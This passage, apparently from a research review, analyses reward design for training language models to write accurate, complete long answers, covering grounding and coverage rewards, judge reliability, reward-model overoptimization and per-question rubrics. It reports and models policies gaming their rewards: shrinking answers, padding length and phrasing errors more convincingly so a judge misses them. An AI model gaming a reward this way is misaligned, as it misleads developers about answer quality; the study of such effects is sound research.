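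The other three rewards are mixtures. The proxy reward follows Chen, Kulikov and colleagues in using general signs of a rich answer. *F* is now the number of supported sentences, and *P* is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one from the untrained model:

$$R_{\text{proxy}} = G + 0.1\log(1+F) + 0.1P$$

The other two use the key points instead:

$$R_{\text{two-part}} = 0.5G + 0.5C \qquad\qquad R_{\text{three-part}} = 0.5G + 0.4C + 0.1P$$

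Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B with GRPO on 4,000 prompts, half of which included a document. They tested the trained models on four sets of factual questions. In the table below, "grounded" is the share of answers with no unsupported sentences, and "claims" is the average number of factual sentences per answer.

| Reward | Qwen: grounded | Qwen: coverage | Qwen: claims | DeepSeek: grounded | DeepSeek: coverage | DeepSeek: claims |
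|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.214 | 0.459 | 16.0 | 0.206 | 0.364 | 19.4 |
| Grounding only | 0.412 | 0.334 | 11.7 | 0.512 | 0.163 | 8.6 |
| Proxy | 0.308 | 0.418 | 19.9 | 0.496 | 0.223 | 8.9 |
| Two-part | 0.258 | 0.480 | 23.0 | 0.499 | 0.457 | 17.3 |
| Three-part | 0.273 | 0.499 | 24.9 | 0.382 | 0.461 | 17.8 |
| Coverage only | 0.097 | 0.546 | 36.0 | 0.149 | 0.528 | 34.5 |

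Rewarding grounding alone nearly doubled Qwen's share of fully grounded answers but cut its coverage by more than a quarter. Rewarding coverage alone raised coverage but lowered the share of fully grounded answers, and it more than doubled the number of claims in the answers. In early runs with the grounding reward, DeepSeek's answers shrank sharply within a few training steps, because writing fewer sentences is the surest way to avoid unsupported ones. Wang and colleagues had to add a penalty for very short answers.

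Most of Qwen's loss of coverage under the grounding reward comes from one test set, biographies written without a document. The untrained model covered about 39 per cent of the key points there, while all five trained models covered 4 or 5 per cent, including the one trained on coverage alone. Training on coverage should not reduce coverage, so the untrained model may have been tested under different conditions. Averaged over the other three sets, the grounding reward moved Qwen from 0.25 to 0.55 on grounding and from 0.48 to 0.43 on coverage. The proxy reward improved both scores over the untrained model, to 0.41 on grounding and 0.55 on coverage. On these three sets, the trade-off is milder and the proxy reward looks better than in the main table.

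Some of the DeepSeek figures are also uncertain. The results for separate test sets match the main table's "grounding only" and "proxy" rows only if those two rows are swapped. For the three-part reward, they average 0.45 on grounding and 0.44 on coverage, while the main table gives 0.382 and 0.461. Either way, both grounding-heavy rewards lowered coverage.

Training DeepSeek with the two-part reward gives the best evidence that grounding and coverage need not conflict. The model ended up about as well grounded as it did under the strict rewards, and its coverage was higher than before training. An untrained model can apparently improve on both at once, and one declines when the reward leaves it out.

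Wang and colleagues also tested the models on tasks unlike the training questions. CL-bench scores answers against a checklist for each task. For creative writing, GPT-4.1 compared each piece with one written by a fixed comparison model.

| Reward | Qwen: CL-bench | Qwen: creative writing | DeepSeek: CL-bench | DeepSeek: creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.126 | 0.208 | 0.064 | 0.046 |
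| Grounding only | 0.090 | 0.108 | 0.017 | 0.016 |
| Proxy | 0.131 | 0.206 | 0.025 | 0.024 |
| Two-part | 0.135 | 0.180 | 0.075 | 0.028 |
| Three-part | 0.136 | 0.292 | 0.095 | 0.058 |
| Coverage only | 0.159 | 0.376 | 0.092 | 0.056 |

The grounding reward made both models worse at both CL-bench and creative writing. The three-part reward was the only one that improved grounding and both tasks on both models. The strong results for coverage alone should be discounted somewhat, because CL-bench is a checklist test, much like the coverage reward, and a judge comparing two stories may favour the longer one, as judges often do. Creative writing also needs little grounding, so a model that has learned to avoid unsupported sentences would be expected to do badly at it.

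An all-or-nothing factual reward can reduce false claims without removing many correct ones. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen3 models a reward of 1 if a checker found no contradiction between the whole answer and a set of retrieved web pages, and 0 if it found one. Qwen3-8B's share of false claims in long answers fell from 76.2 to 45.8 per cent, while the number of correct claims stayed nearly the same. With a reward based on VeriScore, the share fell to 51.7 per cent. (The paper elsewhere gives the starting share as 61.9 per cent.)

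This result may differ from Wang and colleagues' because the two studies counted different things as errors. Wang and colleagues told their judge to mark a factual sentence as unsupported if no passage clearly backed it, so an answer loses its whole reward for a true claim that the document doesn't mention. Chen, Asai and colleagues penalised only contradictions. They also report that the model kept its other skills, which they protected by stopping training if its score on any test of general ability dropped by more than 10 per cent.

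### The exchange rate inside a single number

Any reward that gives a single number sets how much coverage makes up for a given loss of accuracy. Suppose the two Moon answers are scored with a weight of *w* on accuracy and 1 − *w* on coverage. The short answer is fully accurate and half complete, so it scores *w* + 0.5(1 − *w*). The long one is 80 per cent accurate and fully complete, so it scores 0.8*w* + (1 − *w*). The scores are equal when *w* is 5/7, or about 0.71. Training favours the short answer when *w* is higher than this, and the long one, with its false sentence about the Earth's shadow, when *w* is lower.

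Neither choice is always right. Someone looking up a drug dose would presumably want a higher *w* than someone exploring a new hobby. A developer can see and change a weight only if it is written down. A judge told to consider accuracy and comprehensiveness and return one mark has no stated weight. If it gives the short Moon answer 6 and the long one 8, it has either missed the error or in effect used a *w* below 0.71. The developer can't tell which from the marks, and the judge may weigh accuracy against comprehensiveness differently on the next question.

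A written formula can still have unexpected effects. Under Wang and colleagues' three-part reward, an answer with an unsupported sentence can never score higher than a fully grounded one, however much it covers. The fully grounded answer gets at least 0.5, while the other gets at most 0.4 for coverage and 0.1 for preference. Coverage therefore matters mainly when all the answers to a question are fully grounded or none is. Most of Qwen's answers contained an unsupported sentence to begin with, so the second case must have been common.

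Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, sampled eight answers per question from the model before reinforcement learning, checked the claims against Wikipedia and kept the supported ones as a checklist. They also trained a small reward model on the checked claims to predict whether a new claim is true without looking it up. The reward combined the share of the checklist an answer covers, its accuracy on the checklist items it addresses, and the small model's average score for its claims, with minor terms for general quality, format and length. They systematically varied the weights of these terms.

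The results below are for Qwen2.5-14B on LongFact, a set of questions whose answers need several paragraphs. Recall is measured against a fixed 64 claims, so it reflects how much supported content an answer contains, not how much the question calls for. A judge decided the wins.

| Weights: coverage / checklist accuracy / truthfulness model | Accuracy | Recall | Wins against the untrained model |
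|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 68.5% | 0.614 | – |
| 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 67.2% | 0.729 | 95.0% |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 68.9% | 0.748 | 96.4% |
| 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | 70.4% | 0.776 | 94.6% |
| 0, 1/3, 2/3 | 76.1% | 0.642 | 49.2% |
| 0, 0, 1 | 79.3% | 0.633 | 36.8% |

Accuracy and recall rose together across the first three mixtures, although Li and colleagues describe a steady trade-off between them. Recall dropped only when coverage had no weight. On LongWiki, a set of harder questions, this last step reduced recall much more. Accuracy rose from 43.5 per cent before training to 72.4 per cent, while recall fell from 0.661 to 0.369.

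The judge strongly preferred the fuller answers to the most accurate ones. A developer who used its verdicts as the reward would probably have ended up near the top of the table, without ever deciding that fuller answers were worth losing ten to twelve points of accuracy.

The small truthfulness model is also a partial exception to the rule about judges that only read. It looks nothing up during training, yet rewarding its score alone produced the most accurate answers. It had learned from thousands of checked claims by the same model it was scoring, so it had probably learned to recognize which of that model's plausible claims tend to be false. Scoring was also much faster. Li and colleagues' full reward took about 2 seconds per answer, compared with 10.6 seconds for a parallelized FActScore-style check with about 50 searches, although preparing the checklists and reward models took 20 hours.

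### What the policy doesn't know

None of these rewards supplies the policy with facts. Wang and colleagues found that when models wrote biographies without a document, the share of fully grounded answers stayed near zero under every reward, which they attributed to limits in what the models know about the people. Qwen's share fell from about 0.10 to 0.01 or below. The strictness of the measure also contributes, since an answer with 15 claims, each with an independent 80 per cent chance of being supported, would be fully supported only about 3.5 per cent of the time.

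The main exception was DeepSeek with the proxy reward. One judge found its biographies fully grounded 16 per cent of the time, and another found them so 41 per cent of the time. Those biographies contained about five claims by one judge's count and three by the other's, and covered less than 5 per cent of the key points. The policy had learned to make some safe claims, but hardly any of them were what a reader would want to know.

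Chen, Asai and colleagues' results on short questions make the limit easier to see, because short answers are simple to mark. Training cut Qwen3-8B's wrong answers from 60.6 to 27.6 per cent when it was free to reply "I don't know", but its accuracy stayed about the same when it had to give its best guess. The model had learned when not to answer without gaining any knowledge.

The checklist that Li and colleagues use contains only facts that the untrained model stated in at least one of its eight sampled answers. Training can therefore make the policy state those facts more reliably, but it cannot add new ones. Li and colleagues say they chose this limit deliberately, and they suggest retrieval or human-written data for anything the model doesn't already know.

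## Where accuracy stops rising

Training sometimes reaches an accuracy ceiling, a level where accuracy stops rising or starts to fall even though the reward can still go up.

Accuracy can stop rising when the score no longer separates more accurate answers from less accurate ones. The policy may still earn extra reward for a neater layout, but not for correcting its remaining errors. Saturated scores can cause this, and so can a judge that uses the whole scale but misses those errors.

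In a reversal, accuracy falls while the score keeps rising, because whatever raises the score also introduces errors. Yang and colleagues' translation model had a reversal in quality, writing in the wrong language as its reward climbed towards the maximum.

A knowledge limit depends on which facts the policy or the judge has learned. A policy that hasn't learned someone's birth date can only guess it or leave it out, and a judge that hasn't learned it either can't tell which guess to reward.

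Comparing answers side by side may get training past a plateau, but it won't teach the policy facts it lacks, such as a birth date, which need a different remedy. A developer who watches only the reward can't tell a plateau in accuracy from a reversal, since the reward may rise in both cases.

### When adding a claim pays

A toy model with invented numbers illustrates how the judge and the policy together limit accuracy.

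Suppose the policy can add a claim to its answer, and the claim has probability *p* of being true. The judge accepts every true claim and gives it 1 point. It spots a false claim with probability *d* and subtracts *k* points. Otherwise, it accepts the false claim and gives it 1 point.

A true claim always earns 1. A false claim earns 1 with probability 1 − *d* and loses *k* with probability *d*, which averages 1 − *d*(1 + *k*). Since the claim is false with probability 1 − *p*, the expected reward for adding it is

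$$p + (1-p)\,[1 - d(1+k)] = 1 - (1-p)\,d\,(1+k)$$

This is above zero, so adding the claim pays, when

$$p > 1 - \frac{1}{d(1+k)}$$

If the right-hand side is negative, adding any claim raises the reward, even one that is certainly false. With *d* = 0.8 and *k* = 1 the threshold is 0.375, so adding a claim can raise the reward even when the claim is more likely to be false than true.

Suppose the policy has many possible claims, with *p* spread evenly from 0 to 1, and training leads it to write exactly those that raise its expected reward. These are the claims with *p* above the threshold *t*. Their average *p* is halfway between *t* and 1, so their accuracy is (1 + *t*)/2.

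| Errors spotted (*d*) | Penalty (*k*) | Threshold for *p* | Share of possible claims written | Accuracy | Share of true claims kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 100% | 0.50 | 100% |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.375 | 62.5% | 0.69 | 86% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.75 | 75% |
| 1 | 3 | 0.75 | 25% | 0.875 | 44% |

With a penalty of 1, a judge that spots half of the errors gives no higher accuracy than one that spots none, because every claim still adds to the expected reward. Even a judge that spots every error raises accuracy only to 0.75, because the policy still gains by writing claims with *p* between 0.5 and 1, and a quarter of those are false. Raising the penalty to 3 increases accuracy to 0.875, but the policy then writes only a quarter of its possible claims and omits more than half of the true ones.

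Without a penalty for false claims (*k* = 0), accuracy stays at 0.50 even with a perfect judge. ProxyReward's checks worked much like this, since they scored a false statement the same as an omission.

In this model, accuracy can also fall as training continues. Suppose *d* starts at 0.8 and training teaches the policy to phrase its errors more convincingly, lowering *d* to 0.5. Accuracy drops from 0.69 to 0.50, while the average reward per possible claim rises from 0.31 to 0.50.

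Accuracy depends on the policy's knowledge as much as on the judge's. If the policy knew whether each claim was true, every *p* would be 0 or 1, and accuracy would be 100 per cent in the last three rows of the table.

The model omits a lot, and its judge is more reliable than a real one. Real judges sometimes reject true claims, and a heavier penalty then punishes a policy for correct but unusual claims. They also tend to miss plausible errors more often than implausible ones, so *d* probably falls as *p* rises. The model gives every claim the same value, although readers want some facts much more than others, and it sets no limit on length. It also assumes that the policy estimates its own uncertainty correctly.

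### Rewarding only what can be measured

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, study a similar problem in pay. A worker has several tasks, some easier to measure than others, and the employer pays a fixed wage plus a bonus tied to the measurements. If the burden on the worker depends only on total effort, a larger bonus for one task draws effort away from the rest.

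Holmstrom and Milgrom's main example is paying teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder, while opponents expect them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication skills, which the tests don't measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that a fixed wage with no bonus can be the best contract, even when a good measure of some tasks exists. In general, the harder it is to measure the competing tasks, the weaker the bonus should be.

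In a long answer, fluency is easier to measure than truth, just as a teacher's effect on test scores is easier to measure than their effect on curiosity. Giving a teacher only a small bonus for test scores corresponds to training a model lightly, which a developer can do by stopping early or by penalising drift from the frozen copy of the starting model more strongly. The comparison is imperfect because a policy, unlike a teacher, doesn't get tired or save its effort. Its answers do have limited room, so restating a point can crowd out an explanation. But the qualities don't always compete, and in the reward mixtures that Wang and colleagues tested, grounding and coverage sometimes improved together.

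*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines goals that leave something out. In its model, a person values several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but a machine maximises a stand-in goal that counts only some of them. Resources are finite, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another.

They illustrate this with a system that recommends content. The person's utility is the sum of ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four amounts can't add up to more than 100. The best outcome is 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the machine maximises only revenue and engagement, and no attribute can go below zero, it ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1. In their simulation, which starts with high diversity and well-being, total utility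 rises at first, then levels off and falls below its starting point.

Their theorem shows that maximising any fixed incomplete goal eventually pushes utility below any given level if two conditions hold. An ignored attribute must be able to fall low enough, and for every level of utility, the set of feasible states of the world with at least that utility must be compact. Compactness here roughly means that a large enough change in any direction makes the world either impossible or undesirable. If the compactness condition fails, they can construct an incomplete goal that a machine can maximise while utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

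The theorem allows unlimited losses, but the share of true claims in an answer can't fall below zero. General quality scores also seldom ignore accuracy completely, whereas the theorem is closest to the claim model with *d* = 0, in which the judge never spots an error. The early rise in the recommendation example may be just as relevant to training. A policy that starts out rambling and off-topic could become more accurate under a score that rewards only relevance and coherence, until those gains run out.

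Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that a developer can avoid the fall by holding the ignored attributes constant while the machine improves the others. The developer can also update the goal regularly so that it always counts the attributes that matter most at the time. Utility then improves at each step if the machine changes the world slowly and doesn't waste resources. For a policy, updating the goal could mean putting more weight on accuracy once its answers are fluent.

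### Measuring the rise and fall

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far answers can be optimised against a learned score before their quality falls. Because human judgements would have cost too much, they replaced human raters with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, which labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels, then optimised answers against the smaller models while tracking the gold model's score.

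They optimised by reinforcement learning with PPO and by best-of-*n* sampling, which draws *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest score. To measure how far the answers had moved from the original policy's, they used the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which says how much one probability distribution differs from another. If *x* is the square root of that divergence, the gold score followed these curves:

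$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(x) = x\,(\alpha - \beta x) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(x) = x\,(\alpha - \beta \log x)$$

Here α sets the early gain and β sets the later decline, and Gao and colleagues fitted both separately for each method. The best-of-*n* curve peaks at *x* = α/2β with a height of α²/4β, so halving β doubles both the highest gold score and the distance at which it occurs. The small model's own score kept rising after the gold score had peaked. The researchers chose the best-of-*n* formula from results with *n* up to 1,000, then tested its predictions with *n* up to 60,000.

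Larger reward models had a smaller β. More training data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons, since reward models trained on fewer did little better than chance. Increasing the policy from 1.2 to 6 billion parameters barely changed where the gold score peaked. A penalty for drifting from the original policy acted like early stopping and didn't raise the peak, although the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

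Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to answers unlike those the reward model learned from, such as the padded ones that a bias towards length produces. Random error alone can't explain the decline. Suppose a score is true quality plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves with the same spread. An answer that scores 2 points above average is then expected to be 1 point better than average, so raising the score still improves quality, at half the apparent rate.

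The gold score is an overall score, not a measure of accuracy. If the gold model overrates padding, the experiment counts padding as an improvement. The researchers acknowledge that their set-up doesn't capture the gap between the labels and what people want. Their curves are good evidence that optimizing a learned score can eventually lower the gold score it imitates, but accuracy could peak earlier or later than the gold score.

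Using DPO, which has no separate reward model, doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tests DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score, and finds that the curve used for reinforcement learning also fits these methods well. Correcting for length didn't remove the decline and may have made it worse. Smaller models, and models held closer to their starting point, relied more on length.

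More preference data raises the peak only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, treat the true qualities of possible answers as independent draws from a bell curve. They prove that with *M* comparisons and a KL divergence of at most *K*, the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\,K)}$$

When *K* is small, the limit on drift restricts the gain. When *K* exceeds log *M*, where *M* is the number of comparisons, the amount of data restricts the gain instead, and moving the policy further risks a decline. Doubling the gain that the data allows requires raising *M* to the fourth power, for example from 1,000 to a trillion. The upper limit on the gain applies however the developer uses the comparisons.

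Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters, reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest reward model, a curve based on √log *M* explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in the peak gain, compared with 99.0 per cent for one based on log *M* and 57.1 per cent for a straight line in *M*. The results can't distinguish √log *M* from log *M* for that model, but both rise very slowly. The researchers selected or reweighted answers sampled from a fixed model, and they leave tests with policy training and human preferences to later work.

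### Overall scores that improved answers

In theory, rewarding an overall score can help before it hurts, and in several experiments it did. Li and colleagues found that rewarding word overlap with a reference made a small model worse, but they also tried better rewards. These included PrefBERT, their small rating-based reward model, which takes a reference answer as input along with the new one, and a general reward model with 3 billion parameters, which uses no reference. BERTScore uses a language model's internal representations to compare the meaning of an answer with that of the reference. The table shows average ratings from 1 to 5 for Qwen2.5 policies, and the average length of the larger policy's answers.

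| Reward | 1.5B policy, rated by GPT-4 | 3B policy, rated by GPT-4 | 3B policy, rated by people | 3B policy, words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 3.21 | 3.59 | 3.21 | 194 |
| Word overlap | 2.62 | 3.37 | 3.31 | 182 |
| BERTScore | 2.47 | 3.49 | 3.23 | 180 |
| PrefBERT | 3.74 | 3.98 | 3.36 | 258 |
| General reward model | 3.79 | 3.99 | 2.55 | 710 |

PrefBERT clearly improved both policies by GPT-4's ratings, so one learned number per answer can be a useful reward for long text. But it isn't strictly a general quality score, because the reference gives it information about what each question needs. GPT-4 and the human raters also judged overall quality, so the experiment doesn't show whether the answers became more accurate.

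The general reward model is a closer test. Within 60 steps of training with it, the 3B policy was writing answers of the maximum length, 1,024 tokens, and its reward had levelled off. GPT-4 rated this policy highest among the trained 3B models. People rated it well below the untrained model, a drop that a developer checking progress only with GPT-4 would have missed.

The human ratings call for some caution. Four of the researchers rated the responses to 150 prompts themselves, though they didn't see the models' names. PrefBERT's published overall average of 3.36 is also inconsistent with its separate results, which average 3.5 or more on each of the three datasets.

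A general reward works better when the judge can check answers against a source. In *OpenGenAlign*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2025) collected 33,000 pairs of answers based on web pages, restaurant data or news articles. OpenAI's o3 compared each pair for invented content, comprehensiveness, wordiness and, for the web questions, attribution to sources. Its instructions gave the first two the most weight. o3 agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 81 per cent of a sample of 300 pairs.

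A reward model trained on these verdicts picked the preferred answer in 85.9 per cent of test pairs, compared with 78.1 per cent for the best of eight existing reward models. The researchers then used each of these two reward models to train policies with PPO. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy, o3 preferred the trained policy's answers to the untrained policy's 87.7 per cent of the time with the new reward model and 71.9 per cent with the existing one. For a 3-billion-parameter policy, the figures were 81.1 and 71.6 per cent.

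The existing reward model had learned from broader preferences, but it still produced a large improvement on criteria that stress grounding and completeness. This is evidence against the idea that a general score makes answers worse from the start. It is weaker evidence about how the new reward model compares with the old one, because o3 both labelled the new model's training data and judged the results.

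In a more independent test, Zhang and colleagues tried the policies trained with the new reward model on HotpotQA and MuSiQue, two sets of questions that require combining facts from several passages. The 8B policy's score rose from 38.3 to 48.1 on HotpotQA and from 14.6 to 26.4 on MuSiQue, and the 3B policy also improved on both. They didn't report the same test for policies trained with the existing reward model, so the results don't show that every kind of general score would produce these gains. They also compared policies only before and after training, so it's unclear whether scores would have leveled off or fallen in a longer run.

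### Can a reward model be too accurate?

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) report in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* that the best policies came from reward models of moderate accuracy with a moderate amount of policy training. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the ceiling came from the judge's mistakes, because a more accurate judge should then raise it. They trained older, small language models of the T5 family to answer ambiguous factual questions at length, using different versions of a reward model to score factuality, relevance or completeness. Accuracy here means the share of test examples a reward model classifies correctly, not the share of true claims in an answer.

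The study's design doesn't support a strong conclusion from this result. The most accurate reward models were right 69 per cent of the time on relevance, 77 on factuality and 70 on completeness, so even the "highly accurate" models were wrong on about a quarter of the examples or more. For factuality, the models' accuracy ranged only from 64 to 77 per cent.

Chen and colleagues also had no human raters. They graded the trained policies with three other reward models, which were right 69.6 per cent of the time on relevance, 77.8 on factuality and 70.9 on completeness. These graders were barely more accurate than the best reward models being tested. If a policy became more factual in ways a grader couldn't detect, its grade could fall.

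Early stopping may also have distorted the comparison. The researchers stopped a run when the policy's KL divergence from its starting point grew too large. A reward model that changes the policy faster would reach that limit sooner, so the best and worst runs may have differed in training length as well as in their rewards. Chance also partly determines which result is best when researchers compare many combinations of reward model and training length.

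Gao and colleagues made more comparisons, which showed a smoother pattern, and found that reward models with more parameters or more data generally led to better results. Accuracy on ordinary test answers is still a poor guide to how a reward model scores the answers a policy learns to write, but this is a narrower point than the paradox, and reward models that favour length had already made it clear. Accuracy on ordinary test answers can even be a poor guide to how well a reward model scores other kinds of ordinary answers. Zhang and colleagues compared eight existing reward models, and the one with the lowest score on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, was the best on their long-context answers.

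### Whether stronger judges remove the ceiling

In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, larger reward models reduced β smoothly but never brought it to zero. The gold score peaked later and higher, but it still fell. Optimizing against a reward model identical to the gold model would cause no decline, but only because the experiment defines the gold score as the truth. Any errors in the gold model's scores for real answers would remain.

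Collecting fresh judgements as the policy changes can also delay the fall, because the reward model learns from the new kinds of answers. Gao and colleagues calculate that if the fitted coefficients stayed the same and the distances added up, splitting training into *m* rounds with a new reward model each time would raise the final gold score by β*x* log *m*, so four rounds would bring twice the improvement of two. They didn't test this prediction, and they expect it to fail once the rounds become very short.

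New judgements don't help with false beliefs that the rater shares with the policy. Looking up claims helps more, because it raises *d* even for errors that sound plausible. A checklist doesn't solve the problem, because a judge still has to decide whether each answer meets each criterion.

In the claim model, a judge that detects every error and never rejects a true claim prevents the reversal, because the policy can't increase its reward by making its errors more convincing. Accuracy still stops rising at 0.75 when the penalty is 1. A heavier penalty raises that figure by shortening the answer. To raise it without losing true claims, the policy needs better information, for example from searching for sources before it writes.

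## Criteria written for each question

A judge finds more errors and omissions when it has a description of what a good answer to the question contains. Developers can provide this by writing a rubric for each question before training and showing it to the judge but not the policy. Experiments with rubrics also help identify which feature of a general score causes harm, because some of them change the criteria and keep the rest of the judging almost the same.

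### From a reference answer to a reward

Gunjal and colleagues produced rubrics for about 20,000 medical questions and a similar number of science questions. For each question, OpenAI's GPT-4o or o3-mini wrote a list of criteria based on the question and its reference answer. The instructions asked for 7 to 20 criteria, and the average was 7.5. Each criterion had to be a sentence that a non-expert could check without looking anything up. For example, "names a CT scan without contrast dye as the most sensitive test for a stone in the ureter" would meet this requirement, but "shows good knowledge of imaging" would not. The judge then needs much less medical knowledge, but a mistake in the reference answer can end up in the rubric.

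The rubric writer labels each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall, meaning a common mistake to avoid. Gunjal and colleagues turned these labels into weights of 1, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.8. If criterion *j* has weight *w<sub>j</sub>*, and *c<sub>j</sub>* is 1 when the answer meets it and 0 when it doesn't, the reward is

$$R_{\text{sum}} = \frac{\sum_j w_j\,c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

The question about stale bread might have this rubric:

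| Criterion | Label | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Explains that starch crystals cause most staling | Essential | 1.0 |
| Warns against the fridge | Important | 0.7 |
| Mentions that heating softens a stale slice | Optional | 0.3 |
| Avoids the claim that bread goes stale mainly by drying out | Pitfall | 0.8 |

The plain answer meets all four criteria and scores 1, and the fluent answer scores 0. An answer that meets the other three but recommends the fridge scores 2.1/2.8, or 0.75. An answer that is right about the fridge and avoids the drying claim, but doesn't mention starch or heating, scores 0.54. The answer with the bad advice therefore scores higher than the incomplete one, and a developer who dislikes that can change the weights.

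The formula works for pitfall criteria only if they describe *avoiding* the mistake, as in the table, and Gunjal and colleagues say that theirs do. But one version of their instructions tells the rubric writer to describe the mistake itself and give it a negative weight. If a criterion in that form went into the formula with a weight of +0.8, an answer would earn credit for making the mistake.

Gunjal and colleagues also tried leaving the arithmetic to the judge. It reads the question *q*, the answer *y* and the whole rubric, and returns one mark *J* from 1 to 10, which a script then rescales:

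$$R_{\text{whole}} = \text{rescale}\big(J(q,\,y,\,\text{rubric})\big)$$

Three of the rewards that Gunjal and colleagues tested differ only in what the judge reads, apart from small differences in the instructions. The judge reads a rubric, a reference answer, or, for the general score, neither.

### How much the general score helped

Most of the comparisons use HealthBench, which has about 48,000 criteria for its 5,000 conversations, or roughly ten each. A criterion carries positive points for something desirable and negative points for something undesirable. According to *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), about 76 per cent of the criteria concern what should be present and 22.5 per cent what should be absent. A HealthBench score therefore measures coverage more than accuracy, although false advice can lower it.

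Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 3,500 HealthBench questions, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and tested it on 1,000 others.

| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| None | 8.2% |
| Imitating expert answers, without reinforcement learning | 20.4% |
| General score from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Score from 1 to 10, judge sees a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Whole rubric, written by o3-mini without a reference answer | 32.0% |
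| Whole rubric, written by people | 34.8% |
| Whole rubric, written by o3-mini from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Training on the general score nearly tripled the model's starting score and produced more than half of the best reward's gain. In the ProxyReward experiment, by contrast, training on a general judge made every model worse. One likely reason is that this experiment started from the plain version of Qwen2.5-7B, which its developer hadn't trained to follow instructions, so almost any reward for relevant and helpful replies would improve it. The general score raised it to about the level of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the developer's instruction-trained version, which scores 23.6 per cent on the same test. Question-specific rewards took it 8 to 12 points further.

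*RubricHub* (2026), a collection of about 110,000 rubrics, reports a larger lead. Qwen3-14B-Base, trained with these rubrics, scored 22.6 points above the official instruction-trained version on HealthBench. But the training used the rubrics first to select good example answers and then as rewards, so the lead doesn't measure the effect of the reward alone.

Gunjal and colleagues write that even their weakest rubric variant "significantly surpasses" the score with a reference answer, but it scored 32.0 per cent against 31.7. That difference is much too small for such wording. Elsewhere, the paper reports different scores for what seem to be the same set-ups: 32.4 instead of 32.0 for the o3-mini rubrics written without references, and 37.2 instead of 35.9 for those written from references. Differences of about a point are therefore noise. By that standard, the rubrics written by people and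 those o3-mini wrote from references are also about equal.

The 8-point lead of the o3-mini rubrics written without references is well outside this noise. Training on them raised scores on clinicians' criteria, even though they contained only o3-mini's own knowledge and guesses. Rubrics from weaker models did nearly as well, with scores of 31.9 per cent for Qwen-7B-Instruct's, also written without references, and 34.2 per cent for GPT-4o's. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* found no such benefit when researchers revised answers to pass a model's criteria, so training on thousands of questions may teach habits that revising single answers does not.

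### Which feature does the harm

In another experiment, Gunjal and colleagues trained the same model on their own medical and science questions. They included a generic checklist of four criteria that applied to every question: the answer is free of factual errors, covers all essential parts, is concise and meets the user's practical needs. They tested the science models on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test of difficult science questions, and the ± figures are the spread over four runs of the test.

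| Reward | HealthBench | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.2% | 30.3 ± 2.9% |
| General score from 1 to 10 | 24.9% | 34.1 ± 1.0% |
| Score from 1 to 10 with a reference answer | 31.6% | 37.8 ± 3.5% |
| Generic checklist, weighted sum | 24.7% | 34.9 ± 3.7% |
| o3-mini rubrics, weighted sum | 25.6% | 33.3 ± 5.0% |
| GPT-4o rubrics, weighted sum | 29.8% | 30.3 ± 2.0% |
| o3-mini rubrics, one score | 31.1% | 38.6 ± 4.1% |
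| GPT-4o rubrics, one score | 31.9% | 36.6 ± 1.9% |

On HealthBench, the generic checklist, with its four separate verdicts, did no better than a single mark from 1 to 10. The best results came from a single mark given by a judge that had the question's own rubric. These comparisons suggest that using the same criteria for every question does more harm than giving one number for the whole answer.

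The generic checklist had another weakness. Its four equally weighted yes-or-no criteria allow only five different rewards, so many answers must have tied. Gunjal and colleagues avoided this problem in a version trained on HealthBench questions, where the judge read either the generic or the question-specific criteria and gave one mark out of ten. The generic criteria led to a score of 29.0 per cent and the question-specific ones to 37.2. Both used the same scale, so this 8-point gap is the better evidence that using the same criteria for every question does harm. Even so, 29.0 is about five points above the result for the plain general score, which suggests that a judge benefits from written criteria even when they are vague.

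The reference-answer results support the same explanation. A reference answer isn't a checklist, but it shows the judge what the question needs, and it raised the HealthBench score by 7 to 8 points in both experiments. It also lets the judge check some claims against a source other than its own memory, which a general score doesn't allow. These experiments can't separate the two benefits.

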